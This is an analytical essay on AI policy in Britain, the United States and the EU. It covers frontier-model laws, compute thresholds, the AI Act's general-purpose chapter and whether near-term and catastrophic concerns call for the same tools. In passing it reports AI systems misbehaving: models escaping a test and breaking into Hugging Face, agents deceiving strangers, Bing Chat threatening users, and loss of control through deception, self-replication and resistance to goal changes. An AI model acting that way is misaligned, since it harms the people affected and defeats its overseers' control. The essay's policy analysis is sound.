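Ethan Mollick, who studies the effects of AI on work and education, gave a four or five. He said near-term harms and existential risk "tend to be different conversations" and that governments had to manage both. He thought they should build the capacity to respond quickly as harms appeared, because trying to anticipate them all could make things worse. This approach suits problems such as students cheating with chatbots, but it is a poor answer to Yampolskiy's worry that there would be no second chance.

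The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its final report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), on 14 September. The report is mainly about "real damage" to equality, privacy and people's ability to get redress, and its examples include sexualised deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners. The committee wanted an AI bill and a single regulator. In a press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it explained that existing law mostly puts responsibility on the users of AI rather than its designers, and that regulators can't test a system before release or block it.

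It also went further on loss of control than any of the earlier committees. It proposed that Parliament prohibit very powerful systems, including AGI and superintelligence, that risked widespread and very serious harm, for instance because they could "evade effective human control", as Rijo reported. The committee reached this position through human rights law, without a separate inquiry into extinction. It had already decided that the law should ban the most dangerous AI, so it had little reason to exempt these systems.

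Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, had introduced his own Artificial Superintelligence Bill six days earlier. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. A backbencher's bill rarely becomes law without the government's help. The government said this one was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

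### Ministers' response

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a lawyer who thought Narayan was exaggerating, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks being sued but is not forbidden to train. Copyright law also would not protect people in Britain from a system built in California.

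On 12 October Narayan was more open to legislation. In a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he dealt first with social harms such as fake intimate images and then praised the AI Security Institute. He compared it to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors, and argued that expert institutions mattered as well as laws. The comparison weakens his argument, because Parliament gave those inspectors a right to enter factories and the institute has no equivalent right.

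Days later the government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). If Parliament passes it, the clause could provide the power the institute lacks.

On 18 November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed access to models among ten gaps in British law. The other gaps in its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), included the lack of a duty to report incidents, independent checks on companies' safety claims and a power to halt a release. The committee also wanted a framework of digital rights, so its plan covered both near-term and existential concerns. The government had meanwhile missed its deadline for answering the Joint Committee on Human Rights,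 according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

### American federal bodies

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. The framework, published in January 2023, describes how an organisation can assign responsibility for a system and identify, measure and manage its risks. Most of it is about qualities such as reliability, privacy and fairness, but NIST also advised developers to stop safely if a system presents catastrophic risks. The framework could therefore help companies address both near-term and existential concerns.

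The White House's science office published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. It set out five protections: safe and effective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative. The document was not binding and did not cover loss of control to advanced AI, although the same office had openly discussed extinction in 2016.

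President Joe Biden combined the two sets of concerns in an executive order on 30 October 2023. It directed agencies to act against discrimination in areas such as housing and public benefits. It also required companies to tell the government about safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was more than any known model had used. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, because officials were especially worried about engineered diseases. In 2016 the White House had recommended monitoring but had not proposed a duty to disclose. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

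Biden's Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST during the Bletchley summit. It tested models under voluntary agreements, the first of them with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025, within four months of Britain dropping "safety" from its own institute's name, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to concentrate on cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and the risks of foreign AI. He also wanted it to guard against burdensome regulation abroad.

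Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026, the week after he met the heads of the largest American AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission will lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). They are to consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Together, an intelligence chief and a consumer regulator could cover a wide range of risks. But Trump did not say what powers the group would have, and he described its purpose mainly as keeping America ahead (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

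### State laws on frontier models

The most specific legal duties in the United States come from state law. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of experts for advice on frontier models. They reported in June 2025, and he signed a narrower law, SB 53, that September.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. California's legislators thus wrote loss of control into law nine years after British MPs called it "the 'Terminator' question".

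New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) and "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe the two measures' main requirements.

| Law | Takes effect | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, and reports of critical incidents within 15 days |
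| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Reports within 72 hours, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

New York put its supervisors in the state's Department of Financial Services, whose officials already know how to examine large companies. The state has in effect treated frontier AI as another sector to regulate. Illinois has kept its two sets of rules apart. A separate amendment to its Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers.

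### How much did the early documents matter?

Britain's reliance on existing regulators has the clearest link to an early document. In the 2021 strategy, ministers quoted the Lords committee's 2018 finding that sector regulators were best placed to deal with AI, and noted that the government had agreed. They considered whether this was still right, and kept the approach in the 2023 white paper. The committee's finding may have supported a decision that ministers would have made anyway, since the Royal Society had given the same advice and a government trying to attract AI companies had its own reasons to avoid a new law. NIST's framework also definitely originated in an early document, the 2020 act.

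The release of ChatGPT explains the testing institutes better than anything a British committee had written. Within a year of the release, Britain and the United States had announced similar institutes despite their very different early policies, and other governments copied them. Mollick told MPs and peers that ChatGPT had caused "a huge shift in what AI means to people". No comparable chain of documents leads to the institutes. The strategy's sentence on AGI didn't create a body, and neither did the White House's 2016 recommendation to monitor progress.

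The early work on existential risk reached these bodies through people rather than documents. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Jade Leung, who had worked on AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute, became chief technology officer of the British institute. Jason Matheny, who helped lead the White House's 2016 research plan, was running the think tank RAND when, according to Politico, its staff helped draft Biden's order. Holden Karnofsky had hoped for this when he argued in 2016 for funding research early. Researchers on present harms entered government in a similar way. Rashida Richardson, formerly AI Now's director of policy research, was an adviser in the White House science office while it was preparing the Blueprint.

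Before 2020 there was also very little to test. In early 2023 Christiano's research centre tested whether GPT-4, the successor to the model behind the first ChatGPT, could copy itself and acquire money and computing power without help. GPT-4 could not do so effectively, but the test was worth running because the model could write programs and follow a plan. The same test would have been pointless on a program that played Go. An institute founded in 2017 would have waited years for a model worth testing this way, so the early documents probably did not delay such testing by much.

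Early policy choices may still help explain why Britain separated the two sets of concerns. ChatGPT drew governments' attention to frontier models, but it did not force them to set up separate bodies, and Biden's order covered both sets of concerns in one document. British ministers had just confirmed the early preference for regulation by sector, which left no regulator suited to general-purpose models. After ChatGPT's release, they had a reason to fill that gap with a new body.

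Later politics had more effect on what the new bodies could do. Trump's repeal removed rules on both discrimination and frontier models, so a preference for one set of concerns over the other can't explain it. In Britain, Parliament could have drafted a legal right to inspect AI companies in 2017, before there was much to inspect, but ministers also had three years after Bletchley to pass one. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that in those years the government had concentrated on AI's benefits for economic growth.

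## How did the EU's AI Act come to cover general-purpose models?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, began in April 2021 as a law about particular uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or assessing borrowers. General-purpose models have no single use, so almost none of its duties applied to them. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, added rules for these models before the law passed in 2024. Developers of the most capable models must now guard against large-scale harm, including loss of human control. Most duties for high-risk uses start in December 2027 or later.

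### The 2021 proposal

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) followed the approach of its 2020 White Paper and sorted AI by the risk of each use.

| Tier | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring by public authorities; harmful subliminal manipulation | Ban |
| High risk | Software that selects job applicants; AI that keeps a machine safe | Checks before sale, sound data, records and human oversight |
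| Limited risk | Chatbots; deepfakes | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No new duties |

A system's tier depended mainly on its "intended purpose", the use its developer supplied it for. The Commission limited its list of high-risk uses to those whose risks had already appeared or were "likely to materialise in the near future". It could add uses later, but only within areas the law already named.

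The Commission also said it had based the requirements for high-risk systems on its expert group's ethics guidelines. The group had kept long-term risk out of its seven requirements, so the guidelines gave the Commission detailed ideas about data and human oversight but nothing designed for a model that might escape control. This was the most direct way the early preference for near-term concerns entered a law.

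Most people who answered the Commission's consultation preferred this design to rules for all AI. The Commission expected only 5% to 15% of applications to count as high-risk (Kutterer, 2024, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*), an estimate that helped it answer the complaint that it was overregulating a young market.

### A model with no intended purpose

Suppose a company sold a language model that could screen CVs, draft contracts and write software. The high-risk duties would apply if the company marketed the model for screening CVs, but not if it marketed the same model as a general tool. A chatbot built on the model would have to identify itself as AI, but the developer would have almost no duties for the model itself.

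A company selling software to an employment agency could turn the general tool into a CV screener and take on the high-risk duties, but it would need to know how the developer had trained and tested the model. The Commission expected suppliers of such components only to cooperate "as appropriate". Kutterer explains that the Commission was thinking mostly of narrow models trained for one task, whose buyers could ask for the information they needed.

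In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, Slovenia chaired the Council's meetings and proposed turning the gap into an explicit exemption. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) would have treated general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose, and selling or using one would not have triggered any of the law's requirements.

### The Council and Parliament change the text

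France took over the Council chair in 2022 and reversed course, proposing to extend some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. The Council adopted a version of this on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT therefore wasn't the reason governments began to cover general-purpose AI, though it had a large effect on what came next.

The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) left the Commission to work out later how the high-risk requirements would apply. It also let developers avoid these requirements by excluding high-risk uses in their terms. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) called this a loophole that would let developers give up responsibility with "a standard legal disclaimer".

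Parliament was slower, so it had time to react to ChatGPT. In April 2023 a working draft, *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), defined "large training runs" as those that needed computing resources "above a very high threshold". The text that two committees backed the next month was broader. It would have required developers of "foundation models", Parliament's term for general-purpose models, to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023) reported.

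The Council still based its rules on high-risk uses, whereas Parliament put duties on the developer whatever the use. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead.

Spain, which then held the Council presidency, offered a compromise on 28 November. The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) proposed some duties for every general-purpose model and more for models with "systemic risk". A model would be presumed to belong in the upper tier if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's executive order used the same threshold, which no known model had reached. By the time negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, they had cut it to 10²⁵.

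The negotiators also narrowed the duty to evaluate models by recognised methods. The Spanish draft imposed it on every developer of a general-purpose model, but the final law requires such evaluations only for models with systemic risk. Parliament and the Council approved the Act in spring 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August.

### What the added chapter requires

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. A program that only plays chess does not qualify. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission used 10²³ training operations and the ability to generate language as signs of such a model, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

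The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models, could significantly affect the EU, for instance by harming public health, safety or fundamental rights, and can spread through products built on a model. Recital 110, part of the Act's introductory text, lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes and discriminatory content. It also lists help with biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and problems with controlling models.

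The category is therefore wider than catastrophic risk, since false content might qualify without causing deaths. But it brought loss of control into EU law. Parliament had cut a warning about this danger from a non-binding resolution in 2017, yet in 2024 it approved a law that covers a similar concern and is backed by fines.

Abilities are hard to measure before a model exists, so lawmakers chose a number that developers can calculate in advance. The current text of *Article 51* presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, and it must update the threshold when necessary. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training at this scale at tens of millions of euros and stated that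 only a handful of companies made such models.

### An example

Imagine that a company plans a model with 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

Once a company knows that its model will cross the threshold, which may be before training begins, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. The company can argue that the model is an exception, perhaps because it performs no better than much smaller ones, but it has to supply the evidence. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the upper tier.

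Like every developer of a general-purpose model, the company must normally document how it trained and tested the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Because of the systemic risk, it must also:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record and report serious incidents
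- protect the model and the computers that run it from attack

If tests show that the model could help a criminal attack a power company, the developer itself has to deal with that danger. In 2020, sector regulators had no general power to require this.

If the company used half as much text, training would take 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and the extra duties would not apply automatically, even if better methods made the model just as capable. The Commission would have to notice the model and designate it. A threshold based on computation is easy to apply, but it becomes a worse measure of danger as training becomes more efficient.

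### Was the chapter misplaced or too weak?

Like supporters of regulation by sector, opponents of the chapter argued that a product safety law should regulate what people do with AI. This is a good reason to keep the high-risk tier. It is a weaker reason not to add another tier, because rules on legitimate uses do little to stop criminals.

Kutterer was not convinced that the chapter had abandoned the Act's risk-based approach. She worried more that the link between high capability and systemic risk was unclear, and that supervising advanced models would take a lot of expertise and money.

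The Brussels think tank CEPS welcomed the deal because it thought lawmakers had resisted alarm about superintelligence. Its paper *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024) contrasted speculation about extinction with rules for AI in healthcare, hiring and public administration. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had mentioned extinction in a 2023 speech, and CEPS was glad that the Act did not. CEPS wrote in January 2024, before the final text was public, and its praise was conditional on that text keeping the Act's focus on present uses. The recital on problems of control suggests that lawmakers had taken concerns about advanced AI into account more than CEPS realised.

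Other critics wanted the law to require more. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked for vetted outside researchers to be able to inspect models. The final law closed the disclaimer loophole but did not give researchers a general right of access. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from Bruegel, another Brussels think tank, pointed out that developers know some of a model's risks even if they can't list all its uses. OpenAI, for example, knew that the data for GPT-4 was skewed towards English. Bruegel wanted developers of foundation models to identify such risks and test for them, but the final law requires this only for models in the upper tier.

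Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, warned that people who modify a model can improve its abilities or damage its safety features, which can make rules on the original developer ineffective. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes responsible as its provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation, but removing a model's training to refuse dangerous requests can take far less.

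### The code of practice

The Act does not specify how developers should test for risks such as loss of control. Independent experts addressed this in a code of practice, published in July 2025 after consultation with companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

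Developers who sign the safety chapter must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In the chapter, loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Its possible sources include deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed, much as Russell and colleagues described in 2016.

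A signatory first writes a framework that sets out the level of risk it will accept. It then tests the model, estimates the risk and adds safeguards. If the risk is still unacceptable, it must not release the model. It also gives the EU's AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, a report explaining why it is releasing the model. Outside evaluators normally take part in the testing. If a model's weights leak, even if the model copied itself out, the company has five days to report it.

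The code's main weakness is that each company proposes its own limit on acceptable risk, although the AI Office can challenge it. Signing is also voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's duties and show how they do so. According to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*, Google and OpenAI agreed to sign, while Meta refused, arguing that the rules would stifle innovation. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

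### Frontier models first, high-risk uses later

The EU had always planned to start the duties for general-purpose models a year before most duties for high-risk systems. In July 2026 it widened the gap through the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates.

| Rules | Original start | Current start |
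|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as on social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the earlier rules.

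The European Commission justified the Omnibus by citing practical problems that could prevent important parts of the Act from working. It had wanted to link the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of supporting measures, such as technical standards. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Fixed dates give companies more certainty and make it harder for slow preparations to cause an open-ended delay.

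A bank might build a loan-scoring system on the model in the example above. The model's developer must already assess the risk of a cyberattack or loss of control, but the Act's duties on data quality and human oversight in loan scoring will not start until December 2027. A rejected borrower still has rights under data protection and discrimination law, but must wait for the protection that was central to the Commission's 2021 proposal.

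This reverses the order that most early policy documents favoured, but it is weak evidence that fear of catastrophe pushed present harms aside. The EU can supervise a handful of frontier developers from one office, whereas the high-risk rules cover many more companies and need authorities in 27 countries. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight countries had told the Commission their single point of contact, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese outlet Yicai. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The ban began to apply in December 2026, a year before the postponed duties.

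Early rules for frontier models are useful only if officials enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Days before it gained these powers, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the breach from a company blog post.

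The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, when asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said developers should get their advanced models "under control". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

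## Would the same policies have served both sets of concerns?

The same policies would mostly have served both sets of concerns in 2016, but less so as AI became more capable. Testing, incident reporting, audits, transparency and technical staff in government can help with both a biased hiring program and AI that might cause mass deaths, and early policy documents recommended all five. Those documents did not recommend securing model weights, testing for dangerous capabilities or setting compute thresholds, which mainly protect against catastrophe.

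### The White House's argument

The National Science and Technology Council made the strongest case for setting catastrophic risk aside. In its October 2016 report, it argued that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified, so officials did not have to decide who was right.

This argument has three premises: that general AI was at least decades away, that dealing with existing problems of security, privacy and safety was the best way to build the capacity to deal with larger ones, and that research on longer-term capabilities would cover the rest. The officials who introduced the report thought general AI was very unlikely within 20 years.

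Some people who take the risk of extinction seriously accept much of this. In *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the 2023 statement on extinction, found considerable overlap between what safety researchers and fairness researchers wanted from regulation. It thought many proposals written for present harms would also make AI safer. But it promised separate recommendations on increasingly capable general-purpose models, so it evidently thought the overlap was only partial.

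### Nine policy tools

Most of the tools below appeared in earlier proposals and laws, and the AI Act uses similar compute thresholds. A model's weights are the trained numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

| Tool | In the near-term agenda of 2016–2020? | Adopted then? | Which concerns does it serve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Yes | Required for many medical devices; voluntary for self-driving cars | Both, but with different tests |
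| Incident reporting | Yes, for cars and drones | Established in aviation; no general scheme for AI | Both |
| Audits | Yes | Rarely required | Both |
| Transparency | Yes | In part, through data protection guidance | Both, though explaining a loan decision does little to prevent a catastrophe |
| Technical staff in government | Yes | In part, through new advisory bodies | Both |
| Security of model weights | No, only cybersecurity in general | No | Mainly catastrophic risk |
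| Tests for dangerous capabilities | No | No, though OpenAI considered misuse before releasing GPT-2 | Mainly catastrophic risk |
| Compute thresholds | No | No | Mainly catastrophic risk |
| Published safety frameworks | Only something similar for cars | Voluntary, for cars | Either, depending on what they cover |

The council was right about the tools it considered. It pointed out that fairness and safety are related engineering problems, because both require developers to prevent unintended behaviour and produce evidence that they have done so. The safety frameworks that California now requires from frontier developers also resemble the safety letters that American officials asked carmakers for in 2016, so an official who had spent years reading the letters would know what to ask about the frameworks.

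Governments often failed to adopt the tools that would have served both concerns. The council noted that airlines had ways to share data on incidents and safety, while the car industry had no comparable system and consistently reported only fatal accidents. It asked the Department of Transportation to work with companies on sharing more. Seven years later, Muehlhauser (2023) proposed compulsory incident reports for AI in *12 tentative ideas*, a list aimed largely at the most capable models. Muehlhauser also cited aviation as a model, and wanted regulators to hear about close calls as well as actual harm.

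### Where the policies differ

A tool that serves both concerns may still have to work differently for each. The council described a program that captioned most photographs accurately but labelled some close-ups of dark-skinned people "gorilla". To catch this, its developers would have had to check specifically how it labelled faces. Testing for discrimination usually involves comparing a system's error rates across groups in ordinary use, while testing for help with weapons involves searching for the worst answer a determined user can get.

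Suppose a model gives usable instructions for a weapon once in every 10,000 attempts. It behaves safely 99.99% of the time, which would be an excellent result for a hiring program. But if each attempt is independent, the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 10,000 attempts is:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Someone who had audited hiring programs would know to demand evidence before release, but would have to learn a new way to collect it.

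The two sets of concerns can even require opposite policies on openness. In August 2016 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of a contest for programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. The council reported that all the code these programs had produced was now open source, so that others could take it apart and learn from it. This kind of openness suits people who worry about bias, since outsiders can study a published model without asking its maker. But if a company publishes the weights of a model that could help someone engineer a disease, anyone can remove its safeguards, and the company can't recall the copies.

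A government concerned only about bias might encourage companies to publish their models' weights, while one concerned about engineered diseases might forbid it for the most capable models. Officials did not have to choose in 2016, because no model was dangerous enough to justify withholding its weights.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Whether governments should have prepared for more capable AI depends partly on when they could usefully act. The British scholar David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that a technology is easy to change while its harms are still unclear, but slow and expensive to change once businesses and customers depend on it. For example, by the time scientists discovered in the 1950s that car exhaust was causing the smog in Los Angeles, millions of people already drove.

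Barack Obama's approach to AI was vulnerable to the second half of the dilemma. He wanted government to have a light touch while a technology was young and to get more involved as it matured, according to FedScoop's *White House unveils new goals for AI*. But *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. Waiting can make intervention harder, and *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that a later, better-informed intervention may no longer work at all, as when a model's weights have already been published.

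Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he wanted people to keep their options open, prefer decisions that are quick and cheap to correct, and continue looking for mistakes afterwards. By this standard, hiring technical staff is a good early decision, since a government can redeploy them if the danger never appears. Licensing all AI research in 2016 would have been a bad decision, because it would have imposed large costs before anyone knew which research was dangerous.

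The council's own report contains a good example of this approach. In August 2016 American aviation officials began to allow widespread commercial flights by small drones, but only in daylight, at 400 feet or below, within sight of the operator and not over people. They planned to relax these limits as experience showed how to do so safely. They could start with strict limits because they already controlled the airspace. No agency had similar power over general-purpose AI, so none could set strict limits and loosen them later.

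Governments have managed some dangerous technologies well despite knowing little about the exact risks. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives aviation and civilian nuclear power as examples. Both have relatively few facilities or highly standardised designs, as well as competent operators and several layers of protection, so one failure rarely becomes a disaster. The article puts AI in a harder group, technologies so loosely defined that rules easily miss their target. That fairly describes AI as a whole, but frontier models are more like nuclear power in that only a handful of companies can make them.

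### Could governments have planned for more capable AI?

Five months before the council published its argument, Owen Cotton-Barratt gave British MPs one reply to it. He wanted new rules to survive radical improvements in AI, because arrangements tend to stay in place once they are made. On this view, planning for more capable systems would have taken little effort in 2016, while leaving them out could have caused serious problems later.

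The argument that the same policies would have served both sets of concerns is convincing for a few simple measures. Parliament could have given an advisory body an explicit long-term remit by adding one sentence to its terms of reference. The White House could have required leading developers to report their progress instead of asking them to. Its council had already collected researchers' ideas about milestones on the way to general AI, such as one system that could handle a much wider range of loosely defined tasks. The White House could have promised that if AI reached such a milestone, officials would review whether any agency had power over the new systems. If general AI had stayed remote, the government might never have had to hold the review.

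Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, call more broadly for rules designed to produce evidence. They argue that if governments insist on strong evidence before acting, they may never get it, because companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, for example, Microsoft worked on a fix but never published a report on the cause. Casper and colleagues also warn against trusting a good track record, since the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster.

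A duty to report would have been harder to write in 2016 than in 2023. Legislators would have had to decide which developers it covered even though, as the council acknowledged, experts had no single definition of AI. The first reports would probably have contained little about catastrophe. But a reporting duty is fairly easy to correct, and it would have given officials some practice before the information became important.

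Early choices were less rigid than Cotton-Barratt feared, at least in Brussels. The European Commission designed its 2021 proposal around particular uses of AI, but lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models before it became law. The proposal probably made this easier, because lawmakers could amend a text on present harms instead of starting from nothing. Britain had chosen to rely on existing regulators and had no AI bill to amend. By late 2026, its testing institute still had no legal right to access AI models.

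The comparison is some of the best evidence for the council's premise that work on present harms builds the capacity to handle larger ones, though it involves only two cases and the politics differed between them. It also suggests that the capacity came from passing a law, a step the council had not recommended for AI in general.

Defenders of the early documents can reply that nobody could have designed the missing tools before general-purpose models existed. They have a strong case on compute thresholds, which are useful only if more computation reliably makes models more capable. In 2017, a threshold might have singled out a program that played Go. Detailed proposals for frontier models came in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* dealt with foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety, and Muehlhauser's list included licences for developing frontier models and the tracking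 of large computing clusters.

The defence is weaker for the other two tools. In 2016 the council already wanted AI systems to be "secure and resilient to intelligent adversaries", and protecting a valuable model from thieves would have been a small extension. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) suggested assessing the risks of some research before publication, which is close to testing a model for dangerous capabilities. Governments could have developed either idea before ChatGPT, although they would have had few models to apply it to.

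Better tools have not removed the "evidence dilemma" described in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts that governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. Acting slowly may expose people to harm, but acting without enough technical understanding may produce badly designed rules, according to Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*. Tests before release also do not always predict how a model will behave in use.

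### How much of the argument survives?

The council's argument is still a good reason for a government to begin with existing risks. In 2016, addressing those risks covered most of what officials could usefully do about catastrophic ones too. But the argument doesn't justify leaving catastrophic risk out of policy altogether, because policies that are "almost exactly the same" still differ, and someone had to notice when the differences began to matter.

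The argument depends most on the premise about time. If agencies had learned little from regulating cars and loans, or if the research had gone badly, governments with decades to spare could have tried again. But if dangerous models arrived sooner, officials would have to use the capacity and research they already had. The council did little to guarantee that research. It wanted the American government to spend more than the roughly $1.1 billion that went to unclassified AI research in 2015, but it did not reserve any of the money for long-term safety.

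The council's forecast of when general AI would arrive was also about the wrong event, because a model could help someone cause mass deaths without matching people at every cognitive task. In 2025 major developers could not rule out through testing that their models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they released them with extra safeguards, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the experts' review. Even if general AI had still been decades away, the policies of 2016 would no longer have been enough.

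## Did the early assumptions about AI progress hold up?

AI advanced faster than governments expected when they wrote their first policy documents. By late 2026, most of the signs the White House had linked to the approach of general AI had appeared in computer work, though there was much less evidence of them in housework. Governments had also assumed that loss of control would become a problem only with general AI, if at all. But in 2026, AI agents that were still worse than people at many tasks tried to deceive strangers and broke into companies. The near-term harms described in the early documents also happened.

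### The forecasts

| Source | Forecast or judgement |
|---|---|
| Nick Jennings to MPs, May 2016 | General AI is "an extremely long way away" |
| Surveys that Owen Cotton-Barratt cited at the same hearing | The average expert gives even odds of human-level AI by a date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance in the 2020s |
| White House, October 2016 | General AI is "at least decades" away |
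| A survey cited by the White House | 80% of AI researchers expect human-level AI eventually, and half think it at least 50% likely by 2040 |
| House of Lords committee, April 2018 | There has been "little to no progress" towards general AI |

The White House thought general AI very unlikely within 20 years, although half of the researchers in the survey it cited gave it at least even odds within 24. Officials did warn that such predictions were highly uncertain, but that uncertainty included the possibility that general AI would come early.

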